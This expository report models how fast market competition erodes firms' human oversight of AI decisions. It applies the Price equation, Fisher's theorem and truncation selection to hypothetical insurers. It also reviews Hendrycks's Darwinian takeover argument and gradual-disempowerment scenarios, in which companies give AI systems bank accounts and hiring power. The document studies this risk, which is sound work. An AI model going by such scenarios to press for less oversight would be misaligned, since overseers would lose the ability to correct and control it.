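# How fast market selection erodes costly human oversight: the Price equation and variance in fitness

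## What does it mean for competition to select against human oversight?

Two insurance companies of the same size sell the same policies and use the same AI system to decide claims. One pays staff to review the system's decisions, and overrule them if necessary, before they are sent to customers. The other sends them without review. If the staff cost more than they save, the first company has a little less money each year for lower prices, advertising or new offices, and it will probably grow a little more slowly. After enough years, most policyholders will then be with the company that doesn't review decisions, even if nobody at either company changes their mind.

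This report is about how many years competition takes to erode human oversight, and it uses a few terms, several of them from biology. *Human oversight* means that a person reviews, approves or can stop what an AI system does before it takes effect. Reading a summary of last month's decisions does not count. A *trait* is any feature in which the members of a population differ. Here the population is firms, and the trait is whether a firm keeps human oversight. A firm's *fitness* is the factor by which its size changes over some period: 1.05 for a firm that grows 5 percent in a year, 0.9 for one that shrinks by a tenth, and zero for one that closes. A firm can have high fitness without being good in any wider sense.

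A firm's *market share* is its part of the market's total sales. The *oversight share* is the combined market share of all firms that keep human oversight. If one firm with oversight makes half the sales and fifty firms without it split the rest, the oversight share is 50 percent, even though only one of the 51 firms has oversight. *Selection* against oversight is the fall in this share caused by firms with oversight growing more slowly, on average, than firms without it.

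The *cost of oversight* is the productivity or profit margin a firm loses to oversight. The *selection coefficient* is the growth the firm loses per period as a result. Selection acts only on the lost growth, which can be far smaller than the cost of oversight. A firm that gives up two points of margin to pay reviewers need not lose two points of growth, since its owners may accept a lower dividend, or its growth may depend mostly on other things.

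### The argument that competition will remove oversight

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the argument in explicitly Darwinian terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He begins with a story that he labels speculative. In it, AI agents become cheaper and more capable, and companies give them more of the work. People check the outputs carefully at first, but after months or years in which nothing needs correcting, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". Companies go on to give their AI systems vague, open-ended goals, then bank accounts, then the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist these changes lose ground to competitors that adopt them.

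Hendrycks argues that natural selection operates wherever things vary, persist with some resemblance to their earlier versions, and spread at different rates, whether or not they have DNA. AI systems, he argues, do all three. He expects selection to produce AI systems with selfish traits, meaning traits that help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, raise a similar worry without assuming selfish machines. They argue that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state, because AI replaces the human labor and thinking those systems have relied on. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, if machines become the more competitive option in one function after another. A later critique,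 *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), places this work in a new class of gradual scenarios, which all assume that technical progress continues uninterrupted alongside human disempowerment. "Gradual" describes the pace only loosely, since it could mean a loss over ten years or over a hundred.

The argument implies that competition will select against oversight, but not how fast. Hendrycks comes closest to conceding this in his conclusion, where he treats natural selection as assured once its basic conditions hold and leaves open only how intense the pressure will be. He expects intense pressure if AI systems adapt rapidly, if there are many varied systems, or if economic or international competition is fierce. These are reasons to expect more pressure, but they don't quantify it. Its size matters a great deal, because the conditions are met whether oversight lowers a firm's annual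 growth by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points.

He does discuss speed, but for AI systems rather than firms. He writes that several generations of AI systems could fit into minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. Sales shift between firms more slowly. An insurer can replace its claims software overnight and still need years to win another insurer's customers.

A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), criticized this gap. It said that an actual model would be very useful in the paper, and that evolutionary biology and economics both have many. It wanted the model to include two factors in particular. People will, at least for a while, reproduce the AI systems that please them, and they can write incentive contracts for AI systems much as they do for employees. Neither factor gives a rate by itself,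 but either could change the size of the selection and perhaps its direction.

### Selection, copying and decision

Oversight can disappear from a market in three ways. Firms that keep it may shrink or close while other firms grow. Firms may copy a rival that has dismissed its reviewers and seems to be doing well. Or managers may decide on their own to drop oversight to cut costs. Only the first is selection in the strict sense, because it changes the sizes of firms without changing what any of them does.

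Suppose ten firms of equal size share a market, and five of them keep human oversight. A year later, the share of the market under human oversight has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. One manager at one firm could have caused the whole fall by dismissing the firm's reviewers. For selection alone to cause it, the five firms with oversight would have had to shrink by a third while their rivals stayed the same size. Someone who saw only the two percentages could not tell which had happened, and would probably blame competition in either case.

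Hendrycks's story contains all three routes. A company decides to remove its overseers because nothing has gone wrong for a year, corporations with less capable designs copy more capable ones, and the holdouts lose to their competitors, which is selection among firms. He can put all of this under natural selection because he counts AI systems and defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, by imitation or any other means. This way of counting is consistent, but it treats a company's swap of a supervised system for an unsupervised one as selection among AI systems, when among firms it is just one firm changing its practice. The rapid pace he describes includes all that copying and deciding, so it can't simply be applied to the growth and decline of firms.

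*The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, argues that even a ruthless market need not favor selfish AI systems, because the people who select them plan ahead and may prefer docile and obedient ones. The paper agrees with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if superintelligent AI systems reproduced on their own, without human supervision. Foresight seems able to either preserve human oversight or hasten its removal. A manager who plans ahead might keep reviewers for years at a loss, or might dismiss them as soon as a forecast shows a saving, long before any rival has taken a customer.

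### Lewontin's three conditions, applied to firms

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin wrote in 1970 that natural selection requires variation, differences in fitness, and inheritance within a population. All three conditions apply to firms, with some adjustment.

*Variation* means that some firms in the market keep human oversight and others do not. If a law requires every firm to keep it, and every firm complies, growth differences between firms cannot change the oversight share. The same is true once every firm has dropped it, because selection can only spread a practice that some firm already has.

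*Differences in fitness* means that firms with oversight grow at a different average rate from firms without it. For the argument about costs to be right, oversight must also cause some of that difference. Suppose the firms with reviewers mostly serve hospitals, and hospitals are a slow-growing market. The oversight share would then fall even if reviewers were free.

*Inheritance* requires that a firm resemble its earlier self, so it can apply even though firms do not have offspring in the ordinary sense. A company that keeps reviewers this year should tend to have them next year, and if it doubles in size, its new offices should have them too. Hendrycks calls this condition retention and notes that it requires only similarity from one iteration to the next, not copying or reproduction. Firms may well fall short even of that, because they reorganize, change owners and lose institutional knowledge.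 To the extent that they fall short, the effects of selection do not accumulate from year to year.

The conditions determine whether selection happens, and the Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary biology, measures how much happens in a given year.

### The economists' version

Economists had a version of this argument long before anyone worried about AI. The standard theory assumed that firms maximize profits, and critics objected that real managers don't know how. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed setting the managers' reasoning aside. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be traveling later, even though no traveler chose wisely. Alchian described this as the environment *adopting*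 the survivors, as distinct from the survivors *adapting* to it.

One of his examples closely resembles the case of the two insurers. Wages rise, and every businessman tells a survey that he has not adjusted his labor force. But firms that happen to use less labor per unit of capital have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labor even though no firm changed. Selection against human oversight works the same way, with reviewers as the labor and their salaries as the higher wages.

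Alchian argued that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, a milder claim than people sometimes attribute to him. Firms also compete only with their actual rivals. In his comparison with a race, the prize goes to the relatively fastest, "even if all the competitors loaf". An insurer that pays reviewers and still makes a profit meets this standard, although it may lose market share. Alchian also gave imitation a large role, calling it the economic counterpart of heredity, so his mechanism is broader than selection in the strict sense.

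Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that whether the immediate cause of a firm's behavior is "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", firms whose behavior happens to match informed profit maximization will prosper and expand, while the others will tend to lose resources unless someone outside keeps supplying them. If he is right, competition tends to eliminate any practice that costs more than it brings in, including human oversight when it does. The introduction to a 2017 journal issue, *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, notes that Alchian expected selection to produce the relatively better firm, while Friedman needed it to produce the optimal one.

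Friedman describes an outcome but says little about what would bring it about. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked under what conditions an evolutionary process would lead to the same outcome as profit maximization. In his account, which he later developed with Richard Nelson, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, so profit maximizers, whose earnings grow fastest, eventually dominate the market. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that Nelson and Winter got this result in a model where prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. These assumptions guarantee that the same kind of firm is always fittest. When prices can move, the ranking of firms by profit can change as capital shifts between them, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones. The profitability of oversight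 could change in a similar way. If customers would pay extra for claims checked by a person, and fewer and fewer insurers offered this, the remaining reviewers might start to bring in more than they cost.

Selection can also be slow. Firms take time to start up, fail and change, so a market can be far from the state that selection is pushing it toward. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites 1994 simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition among organizations took a very long time to approach a steady state. In many cases a weaker strategy was never displaced, because it had become established early. Friedman could therefore be right about where a market eventually ends up, but his argument could still be of little use for predicting what it will look like in fifteen years.

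### Slow selection and nearly neutral selection

In an illustrative example, human oversight lowers a firm's annual growth by 1 percentage point. Growth also varies for reasons unrelated to oversight, such as a lost contract or a lucky product, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If this variation is normally distributed, a firm's growth will be more than 30 points above or below its average in about one year out of three. Firms with oversight start with half the market.

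Selection is probably slow in this market because oversight lowers a firm's expected growth by only one point. The 30 points of variation from luck are not the reason. If every firm grew at exactly its expected rate, the oversight share would still fall only a little each year. If oversight lowered growth by 20 points, the share would fall quickly.

The 30 matters for whether oversight is *nearly neutral*, a term from genetics for a trait whose effect on growth is so small that chance largely decides what becomes of it. Biologists call the changes that chance produces *drift*. In a market of only four firms, one with reviewers might win an enormous customer and double in size, which increases the share of the market that has oversight. One without reviewers might lose a lawsuit. A few events like these will outweigh a one-point handicap for many years. With several thousand firms of similar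 size, good and bad luck mostly cancel out within each group, so the one-point difference largely determines the outcome. Oversight then loses slowly and almost surely, even though it costs each firm the same as in the four-firm market. With four firms the result is close to a coin toss, and drift can remove oversight about as easily as it can leave every firm with reviewers.

Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show how badly luck can mislead an observer. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Alchian concluded that a business's survival for a hundred years is no evidence of skill until one knows how many businesses started out. The same caution applies when a large firm flourishes,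 whether it has kept its human reviewers for twenty years or dismissed them.

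## How does the Price equation turn a cost into a rate of decline?

The Price equation divides the change in a population's average trait between two dates into two parts. One comes from some members growing faster than others, and the other comes from members changing the trait themselves. In a market where only some firms keep human oversight, the first part is selection in the strict sense. Anyone who knows each firm's size and oversight practice at both dates can calculate this part.

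George Price published the equation in 1970 and a more general version in 1972. He developed it while studying the evolution of altruism among relatives, but he saw that it applied more widely. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes him as writing that the first version holds "even for imaginary species with more than two sexes", and that the mathematics of the second "applies not only to genetical selection but to selection in general". Price also wrote a manuscript on a general theory of selection, which was published after his death. The derivation doesn't require genes or offspring, so the equation also applies to firms.

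### Selection and transmission in a market of three insurers

In a hypothetical market, three insurers have combined sales of $100 million. During the year, insurer A's sales fall by a tenth, B's and C's each grow by a tenth, and C dismisses its reviewers.

| Insurer | Sales at start | Growth factor (w) | Sales at end | Oversight at start | Oversight at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50m | 0.9 | $45m | yes (1) | yes (1) |
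| B | $30m | 1.1 | $33m | no (0) | no (0) |
| C | $20m | 1.1 | $22m | yes (1) | no (0) |

The oversight share fell by 25 points, from 70 percent at the start (A and C) to 45 percent at the end (A alone).

Let q be a firm's market share at the start of the year, w its growth factor, and z its trait, which is 1 if the firm keeps oversight and 0 if it doesn't. The market's average trait is the sum of z × q over all firms. Because z is always 1 or 0, this average equals the oversight share, here 0.7. Let W be the whole market's growth factor, which is the average of w weighted by q. Here W is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 1, since total sales did not change.

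A firm's share at the end of the year is q × w / W, so it rises if the firm grew faster than the market. The firm's trait at the end is z + Δz, where Δz is the change in its own practice: −1 for C, and 0 for the other two. The new average trait is therefore the sum, over all firms, of

(q × w / W) × (z + Δz)

Multiplying this out gives one sum with z in it and another with Δz. If E( ) stands for an average weighted by starting market shares, the two sums are E(wz) / W and E(wΔz) / W. Subtracting the old average trait, E(z), leaves the change:

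change in average trait = [E(wz) − W × E(z)] / W + E(wΔz) / W

Since W is the average of w, the expression in square brackets is the covariance of w and z, by definition. This gives the Price equation:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / W + E(wΔz) / W

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. For each firm, we multiply the gap between its growth factor and the market's by the gap between its trait and the average trait. We then average these products, weighted by market share. If firms with oversight mostly grow more slowly than the market, the products are mostly negative, and so is the covariance. If growth has nothing to do with oversight, the products roughly cancel. Among the three insurers, A contributes 0.5 × (−0.1) × 0.3 = −0.015, B contributes −0.021 and C contributes +0.006, for a covariance of −0.03.

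The equation's first term, the *selection term*, is −3 points here because A lost 5 points of market share while C, which began the year with reviewers, gained 2. The second, the *transmission term*, is named for parents transmitting traits to their offspring. It is −22 points because C dropped oversight and had 22 percent of the market by the end of the year. Selection accounts for only 3 of the 25 points. Frank stresses that the second term includes everything the selection term leaves out, whatever its cause.

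Frank also derives a second way to make the split, which pairs each firm's growth with its trait at the end of the year and counts changes of practice at the firms' starting sizes. For the three insurers, this version gives −5 points for selection and −20 for transmission, with the same total. The philosopher Samir Okasha strongly prefers this version because growth affects only the selection term, while Frank would use whichever suits the problem. Both versions give the same split if no firm changes its practice.

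### Mergers, spin-offs and start-ups

Stan Metcalfe, who had based his own account of competition on an older theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher, remarked in 2002 that evolutionary economists had been using Price's equation for years "without realising it". Andersen, in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* (2004), then wrote out the equation for firms, defining w as one plus a firm's growth rate. He calls the second term the innovation effect because in firms it includes invention, imitation and learning.

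To apply the equation to a real market, a researcher needs two censuses of its firms and a way to match the firms between them. *The signs of change in economic evolution* (Andersen and Holm, 2014) gives rules for matching after spin-offs and mergers. A spin-off counts as part of the firm it came from. If two firms merge, the researcher divides the merged company between them in proportion to their original sizes. Suppose an insurer without reviewers buys one that has them and then dismisses the reviewers. These rules put the loss of oversight in the transmission term, rather than treating it as the elimination of a firm by competition, because the acquired business still exists and has changed its practice.

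A firm that closes has a growth factor of zero, so the selection term covers it. A start-up is harder to place because it has no counterpart in the earlier period. Andersen and Holm handle this by adding a separate entry effect to the equation. This effect might not be small for human oversight, since a new insurer can use AI from its first day and never hire a reviewer. If such start-ups took 2 percent of a market in one year, and half of that market had been under oversight, the oversight share would fall from 50 to 49 percent even with no selection among existing firms.

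### The formula for a yes-or-no trait

We can isolate the effect of selection by assuming that no firm changes its practice and no new firm enters. The first assumption, which biologists would call faithful inheritance, makes every Δz zero, so the transmission term vanishes.

Let p be the oversight share. Firms without oversight grow on average by a factor of 1, and firms with oversight by a factor of 1 − s, where s is the selection coefficient. Individual firms can do better or worse than this, since the formula uses only the two averages. E(wz) is then p(1 − s), because firms without oversight have a z of 0 and add nothing. W is p(1 − s) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − sp. The covariance is therefore

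Cov(w, z) = p(1 − s) − p(1 − sp) = −s p(1 − p)

The Price equation divides this by W, which is very close to 1 when s is small. So each year the oversight share changes by about

−s p(1 − p)

In the running example, oversight lowers growth by one point, so the growth factors are 1.00 without it and 0.99 with it. The oversight share, p, starts at 0.5. After one year it changes by −0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.0025, falling from 50 to 49.75 percent. The cost of oversight in salaries or profit margin enters the formula only through s.

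The factor p(1 − p) makes the decline fastest when the market is evenly split. It is 0.25 at 50 percent, 0.09 at 90 or 10 percent, and about 0.01 at 99 or 1 percent. In the example, the oversight share would fall by 0.25 percentage points a year at 50 percent, but by only about 0.01 percentage points a year at 99 or 1 percent.

The share of the market with oversight declines slowly both when it is near 100 percent and when it is near zero, but for different reasons. When 99 percent of the market has oversight, almost every competitor pays for it too, so a firm with reviewers grows at nearly the same rate as the market and keeps nearly all of its share. When only 1 percent has oversight, each remaining firm loses almost 1 percent of its share every year, but together these firms have very little share left to lose. In general, a firm with reviewers loses a fraction of about s(1 − p) of its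 market share each year. Its manager would therefore feel growing pressure for as long as rivals without oversight kept gaining share, even after the market-wide decline had begun to slow.

### How many years the decline takes

The yearly fall depends on p, so multiplying the first year's fall by the number of years gives the wrong total. The odds, p/(1 − p), are easier to work with. They are the sales of firms with oversight divided by the sales of firms without it. An oversight share of 90 percent means odds of 9, and a share of 10 percent means odds of 1/9. In the standing example, the sales of firms with oversight shrink by 1 percent a year relative to the sales of firms without it, so the odds fall by exactly 1 percent a year, whatever the current share is.

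The odds are multiplied by 0.99 each year, so their natural logarithm, the *log-odds* ln(p/(1 − p)), falls by −ln(0.99), which is 0.01005, or approximately s. A fall in p from 90 to 10 percent divides the odds by 81, which lowers the log-odds by ln 81, or 4.39. At 0.01005 a year, this takes 437 years.

The same calculation for other values of s gives these times:

| Growth lost per year (s) | Fall in the first year, from 50% | Years from 50% to 10% | Years from 90% to 10% |
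|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.025 points | 2,196 | 4,392 |
| 1% | 0.25 points | 219 | 437 |
| 5% | 1.3 points | 43 | 86 |
| 10% | 2.6 points | 21 | 42 |
| 20% | 5.6 points | 10 | 20 |

The times are almost inversely proportional to s, so overestimating s by some factor shortens the forecast by about the same factor. Someone who thinks oversight lowers a firm's growth by 5 percentage points, when it really lowers it by 1, will expect the decline to take 86 years instead of 437.

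No market will stay unchanged for 437 years, so that figure is mostly useful for expressing a slow yearly rate. In the standing example, the oversight share would change rather little over periods that a regulator might plan for, falling from 50 percent to 47.5 percent after ten years and to 37.7 percent after fifty. The decline can be even slower in its early stages. If 99 percent of the market started with oversight, selection would take 239 years to bring the share down to 90 percent, longer than it would then take to go from 90 to 50.

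### The objection that the equation is only an identity

The Price equation is true of any two censuses, whatever happened between them, and critics have argued that this makes it nearly empty. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield wrote in a 2011 book that it can fool people into believing they have built a model. Matthijs van Veelen, an economist in Amsterdam, and several colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you always have to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank, who quotes both, agrees that the equation is a tautology and notes that he called it one in 1995. He also accepts that it can't solve any problem that other methods can't. He defends it by arguing that much of mathematics rewrites the same quantity in different forms, and that some forms make it easier to see what matters. The Price equation, for example, shows that measuring selection requires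 knowing one covariance.

The critics are right that the equation can't forecast anything by itself. The 437 years come from assumptions added in the derivation: two kinds of firm, faithful inheritance, no entry and a constant s. Frank distinguishes two ways of using the equation. One is to infer from two censuses how strong selection was, which is measurement and needs no theory of why firms grow. The other is to assume how fast each type grows and deduce the next census, which gives a good forecast only if the assumed growth rates are right.

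According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in August 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population. The formula for a yes-or-no trait shows what he meant. The covariance in the running example, −0.0025, is the product of s, the selection pressure, and p(1 − p), which describes how the market divides between the two kinds of firm. If the covariance halved over some decades, an observer could not tell from that alone whether oversight had become cheaper or just rarer.

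A related complaint is that the equation covers only one step. It gives the new average trait, but the next step requires a new covariance. Frank and van Veelen agree that going further depends on the assumptions people add to the equation. The problem is easy to solve with a yes-or-no trait because, as *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains, the average determines the whole distribution when there are only two types. If 40 percent of the market has oversight, then 60 percent doesn't, and the calculation can go on to the next year as long as s is known.

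Van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, raises a more technical objection. He shows that there is a family of equations like Price's, one for each statistical model of how a trait affects growth, and that all of them are identities. As a joke, he rewrites Price's equation to include Planck's constant and the number of times Denmark has won the Eurovision Song Contest, and it remains true. An equation can therefore be true even if its terms mean nothing. They are meaningful only if the model behind them matches how growth actually depends on the trait.

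One of van Veelen's examples can easily be adapted to firms. Suppose that reviewing half of all decisions costs a firm 0.5 points of growth, and reviewing all of them costs 2 points. In a market where firms review either none or half, a straight line fitted to the data puts the cost of full oversight at 1 point. In a market where they review either half or all, the line puts it at 3 points, although the true costs are the same in both markets. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), van Veelen treats a coefficient that changes with the make-up of the population in this way as a sign that the model is wrong.

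This problem doesn't arise with a yes-or-no trait, as van Veelen notes, because a straight line can always pass through two points. A missing cause can still distort the estimate, which he also discusses. For example, if firms with reviewers mostly serve a slow-growing market such as hospitals, the measured s will overstate how much oversight slows growth.

### When s changes from year to year

The table's least realistic assumption is probably that s is constant. Reviewers' wages change, AI systems make fewer or different mistakes, and rivals find new ways to use the money they save. Andersen recommends using the equation for relatively short periods for this sort of reason. Selection pressures change as a population fills its market and as the other industries it deals with evolve.

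The calculation can include a changing s, because the log-odds fall by about s each year and the yearly amounts add up. Suppose the standing example runs for twenty years with s at 1 percent, and then better AI raises the growth advantage of unsupervised firms to 5 percent. The oversight share would be about 45 percent at the time of the change, and it would reach 10 percent after 59 years in total instead of 219. But s could also fall if customers paid more for human review as it became scarce. If s dropped to zero once the oversight share had fallen to 20 percent, selection would never bring it down to 10. The Price equation can describe either history equally well afterwards, but it can't predict which one will occur.

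The number of firms matters too, because −s p(1 − p) is strictly the expected change only in a very large population. Van Veelen gives an example with a population of two, in which one member has either 0 or 2 offspring and the other has either 1 or 3, with equal chances. Using the average numbers, 1 and 2, the formula gives a rise of 16.7 percentage points in the second type's share. But averaging the change over the four possible outcomes gives a rise of 23.3 points. The gap closes as the population grows, so the formula should be more accurate for a market of several thousand firms than for a market of four.

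## Does noise in firms' fortunes slow selection?

The formula for the yearly fall in the oversight share, s p(1 − p), contains no term for luck. In the running example, the share falls by 0.25 points in the first year whether unrelated causes move firms' growth by 30 points or not at all. That looks suspicious because, in the 30-point case, luck moves a typical firm's growth thirty times as much as oversight does, and so much noise might be expected to slow the shift toward lower-cost firms.

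Noise sometimes slows selection, depending on how a firm's performance affects its growth. If losing a point of performance reduces every firm's growth by the same amount, however well or badly the firm is otherwise doing, noise doesn't change the expected speed of selection. But if a fixed fraction of firms, the worst performers, closes each year, doubling the noise roughly halves the speed.

### Fisher's theorem and the variance that firms pass on

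R. A. Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection*, from 1930, ties the speed of selection to the variance of fitness. The Price equation yields it in one step. The trait z can be anything, so it can be fitness itself. The covariance of w with itself is the variance of w, and if every firm keeps the same growth factor from one year to the next, the transmission term is zero. That leaves

change in average fitness = Var(w) / W

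Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the theorem this way. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls under these conditions. Harris notes that this guarantee no longer holds once mutation is more than negligible. In his model, where an AI system designs successors that may have little in common with it, average fitness can even shrink toward zero.

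Luck also violates the theorem's condition, because a lucky year doesn't usually repeat itself. An insurer that wins a huge contract and grows by 40 percent ends the year with a bigger market share, but its expected growth for next year is unchanged. In the standing example, the variance of growth is 0.3 squared, or 0.09, so applying the theorem would imply that the market's average growth rises by about 9 percentage points each year, which doesn't happen in any market. In the Price equation, the selection term adds about 9 points to average growth and the transmission term subtracts nearly all of them.

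Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, separates the two by writing fitness as a sum:

w = g + ε

A firm's growth is w = g + ε, where g is the part its inherited trait predicts and ε is everything else. The variance of w is the variance of g plus the variance of ε, and if firms don't pass on ε, only the variance of g produces lasting change. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) gives the short proof. Regression makes g and ε uncorrelated, so the covariance of g with w equals the variance of g. Biologists call the variance of g the genetic variance in fitness, but for firms *heritable variance* is a better name.

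If oversight is the only inherited trait, g is 1 for firms without it and 1 − s for firms with it. The variance of g is then s²p(1 − p), which in the standing example is 0.0001 × 0.25 = 0.000025, or about 0.03 percent of the total variance of 0.09. The market's average growth rises by the same amount, from −0.5 to −0.4975 percent, as the oversight share falls from 50 to 49.75 percent. The s is squared because the theorem measures the change in average growth. The oversight share itself changes by s p(1 − p), which is a hundred times as much.

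Even with the right variance, the theorem doesn't forecast how fast firms will grow. According to Frank, Fisher protested in 1941 that he had never been writing about changes in average fitness, and couldn't see why the geneticist Sewall Wright kept claiming he had. Fisher wanted to isolate the effect of selection while holding everything else constant, and his 1930 book opens with "Natural Selection is not Evolution." Suppose low-cost insurers expand, prices fall, and every insurer grows more slowly as a result. Average growth could then drop even though selection had favored the faster-growing firms. Fisher would have attributed that drop to a changed environment. Price and the mathematician Warren Ewens both understood Fisher's aim but disputed his definitions.

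### Why 0.03 percent isn't a slowdown

The 0.03 percent is a poor measure of how strong selection against oversight is, because it depends on the amount of luck, which accounts for the other 99.97 percent of the variance. The heritable variance doesn't depend on luck. If the standard deviation of luck doubled to 60 points, the total variance would quadruple to 0.36 and oversight's part of it would drop to 0.007 percent, but the oversight share would still be expected to fall by 0.25 points in the first year.

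Regressing firms' growth on oversight would give an R² of 0.0003, which is the same 0.03 percent. With an R² this low, oversight barely helps predict any single firm's growth. But the R² is a poor guide to how the oversight share changes in a market with many firms, because that share depends on the difference between the two group averages.

Noise does make the difference hard to detect. With equal numbers of firms in each group, a 1-point gap in growth reaches twice its standard error only after about 14,400 firm-years of data, such as 1,440 firms observed for ten years. Competition could therefore erode oversight in an industry for decades while every study of that industry found no significant effect.

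### Metcalfe's version for competing firms

Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, applied the theorem to economics. What he calls Fisher's Principle relates the rate of change of each moment of a population of firms (its average, variance, lopsidedness and so on) to the higher moments. The variance among firms determines how fast their average changes, and the lopsidedness of the spread determines how fast the variance changes.

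The variance of the oversight trait is p(1 − p), and each year it changes by about −s times the third moment, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). The third moment is negative while oversight holds more than half the market and positive afterwards. The variance therefore grows until oversight falls to half the market and then shrinks, so oversight's decline speeds up and then slows.

Metcalfe's main interest in that paper is increasing returns, where a firm's growth lowers its costs. If a large insurer can spread the cost of training reviewers over more policies, then one that grows by chance ends up with cheaper oversight. A lucky year then leaves a lasting advantage, which makes luck partly heritable.

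Firms also pass on advantages that have nothing to do with luck or oversight. Metcalfe (2010), in *Investment in the Theory of Evolutionary Competition*, lets firms differ in both unit costs and how much they invest, and finds that selection on two dimensions is fundamentally different from selection on one. Suppose an insurer without reviewers earns a 10 percent margin and reinvests half of it, while an insurer with reviewers earns 9 percent and reinvests 60 percent. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the insurer with reviewers grows faster despite its higher costs (5.4 against 5.0). Such differences average out across the market, as luck does, if willingness to invest is unrelated to oversight, but not if cautious, patient owners tend both to invest more and to keep reviewers.

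### When luck simply adds to growth

The simplest assumption is that a firm's growth factor is 1, minus s if it keeps oversight, plus luck. Written with z as the yes-or-no trait, w = 1 − sz + ε, and the covariance in the Price equation is

Cov(w, z) = −s p(1 − p) + Cov(ε, z)

The last term is zero if luck is unrelated to oversight, so the spread of luck doesn't affect the result. Suppose half of all firms have a good year, which adds 30 percentage points to their growth, and the other half have a bad year, which subtracts 30. Firms without reviewers grow by factors of 1.30 and 0.70, which average 1.00. Firms with reviewers grow by factors of 1.29 and 0.69, which average 0.99. Replacing 30 with 5 or 60 changes all four growth factors but leaves both averages the same.

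The result also holds when luck multiplies fitness instead of adding to it. *Background selection in recombining genomes and its consequences* (2026) uses a model in which an organism's trait is the sum of many genetic effects and a random environmental effect, and fitness falls exponentially as the trait increases. The selection coefficient of a gene is then approximately its effect on the trait divided by a constant for how steeply fitness falls. The environmental variance doesn't appear in the formula because the exponential of a sum is a product, so luck multiplies each organism's fitness by a random factor. The average of this factor is the same in both groups and cancels when they are compared.

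In a market with few firms, drift can still move the oversight share far from its expected path, but it is about as likely to move the share above that path as below it.

### When the worst performers close

Now suppose that a firm's performance affects only whether it survives. Each year, the 10% of firms with the lowest profit margins close, and the survivors take over the closed firms' customers in proportion to their own size. Oversight lowers a firm's margin by k, and margins also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of σx.

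Oversight now makes no difference to whether most firms survive, because their margins are too far above or below the cutoff. It matters only for a firm within k of the cutoff, where the cost of the reviewers can push it under. The more widely margins vary, the fewer firms are that close. If margins are normally distributed and k is 1 point, about 1.8 percent of firms are in that band when σx is 10 points, and about 0.9 percent when σx is 20 points.

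The population geneticists Motoo Kimura and James Crow worked out the general result in 1978, for a gene with a small effect on a trait that many other genes and the environment also influence. A gene that lowers the trait slightly has the same effect on survival as a slightly higher cutoff for its carriers, and the strength of selection follows from the number of individuals this catches. For normally distributed traits it comes to

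s = i × k / σx

The *selection intensity*, i, is the distance between the average performance of the survivors and the average before anyone was eliminated, measured in standard deviations. It is about 0.195 when the worst 10 percent are eliminated. *Common QTL Affect the Rate of Tomato Seed Germination* gives the equivalent formula from Douglas Falconer's work, s = iD, where D is a gene's effect in standard deviations, and uses it to estimate D for tomato genes from the change in their frequency under selection.

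If k is 1 point and σx is 10 points, s is 0.195 × 1/10, or about 2 percent. In a market split evenly between firms with and without reviewers, about 10.9 percent of firms with reviewers would close in a year, against 9.1 percent of those without. The oversight share would take roughly 113 years to fall from 50 to 10 percent. If σx is 20 points, s is only about 1 percent, and the same fall would take roughly 225 years.

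| Firms closing each year | Selection intensity (i) | s if σx is 10 points | s if σx is 20 points | s if σx is 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.027 | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 0.109 | 1.1% | 0.54% | 0.36% |
| 10% | 0.195 | 2.0% | 0.98% | 0.65% |
| 20% | 0.350 | 3.5% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The formula requires k to be small compared with σx, and it fails badly when luck plays no part. Every firm with reviewers would then rank below every firm without them, so only firms with reviewers would close. Starting from an even split, oversight would be gone in the seventh year. Compared with this case, noise extends the survival of oversight from a few years to a century or more.

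Real closures don't follow a sharp cutoff, since some weak firms are rescued and some decent ones close. Crow and Kimura compared sharp and gradual cutoffs in 1979. A sharp cutoff was the most efficient, but letting fitness rise steadily over one or two standard deviations lowered efficiency only moderately.

The same formula also applies when growth rises in step with performance, but in that market noise does not slow selection. If a firm that is 30 points luckier also grows by 30 points more, lucky firms gain market share, and the size-weighted average performance rises by 0.30 standard deviations in a year. That gives an i of 0.30 and an s of 0.30 × 1/30, or 1 percent. When the spread of luck doubles to 60 points, i doubles to 0.60 and s is still 1 percent. When a fixed tenth of firms closes, i stays at 0.195 however much luck varies, so s falls as σx rises.

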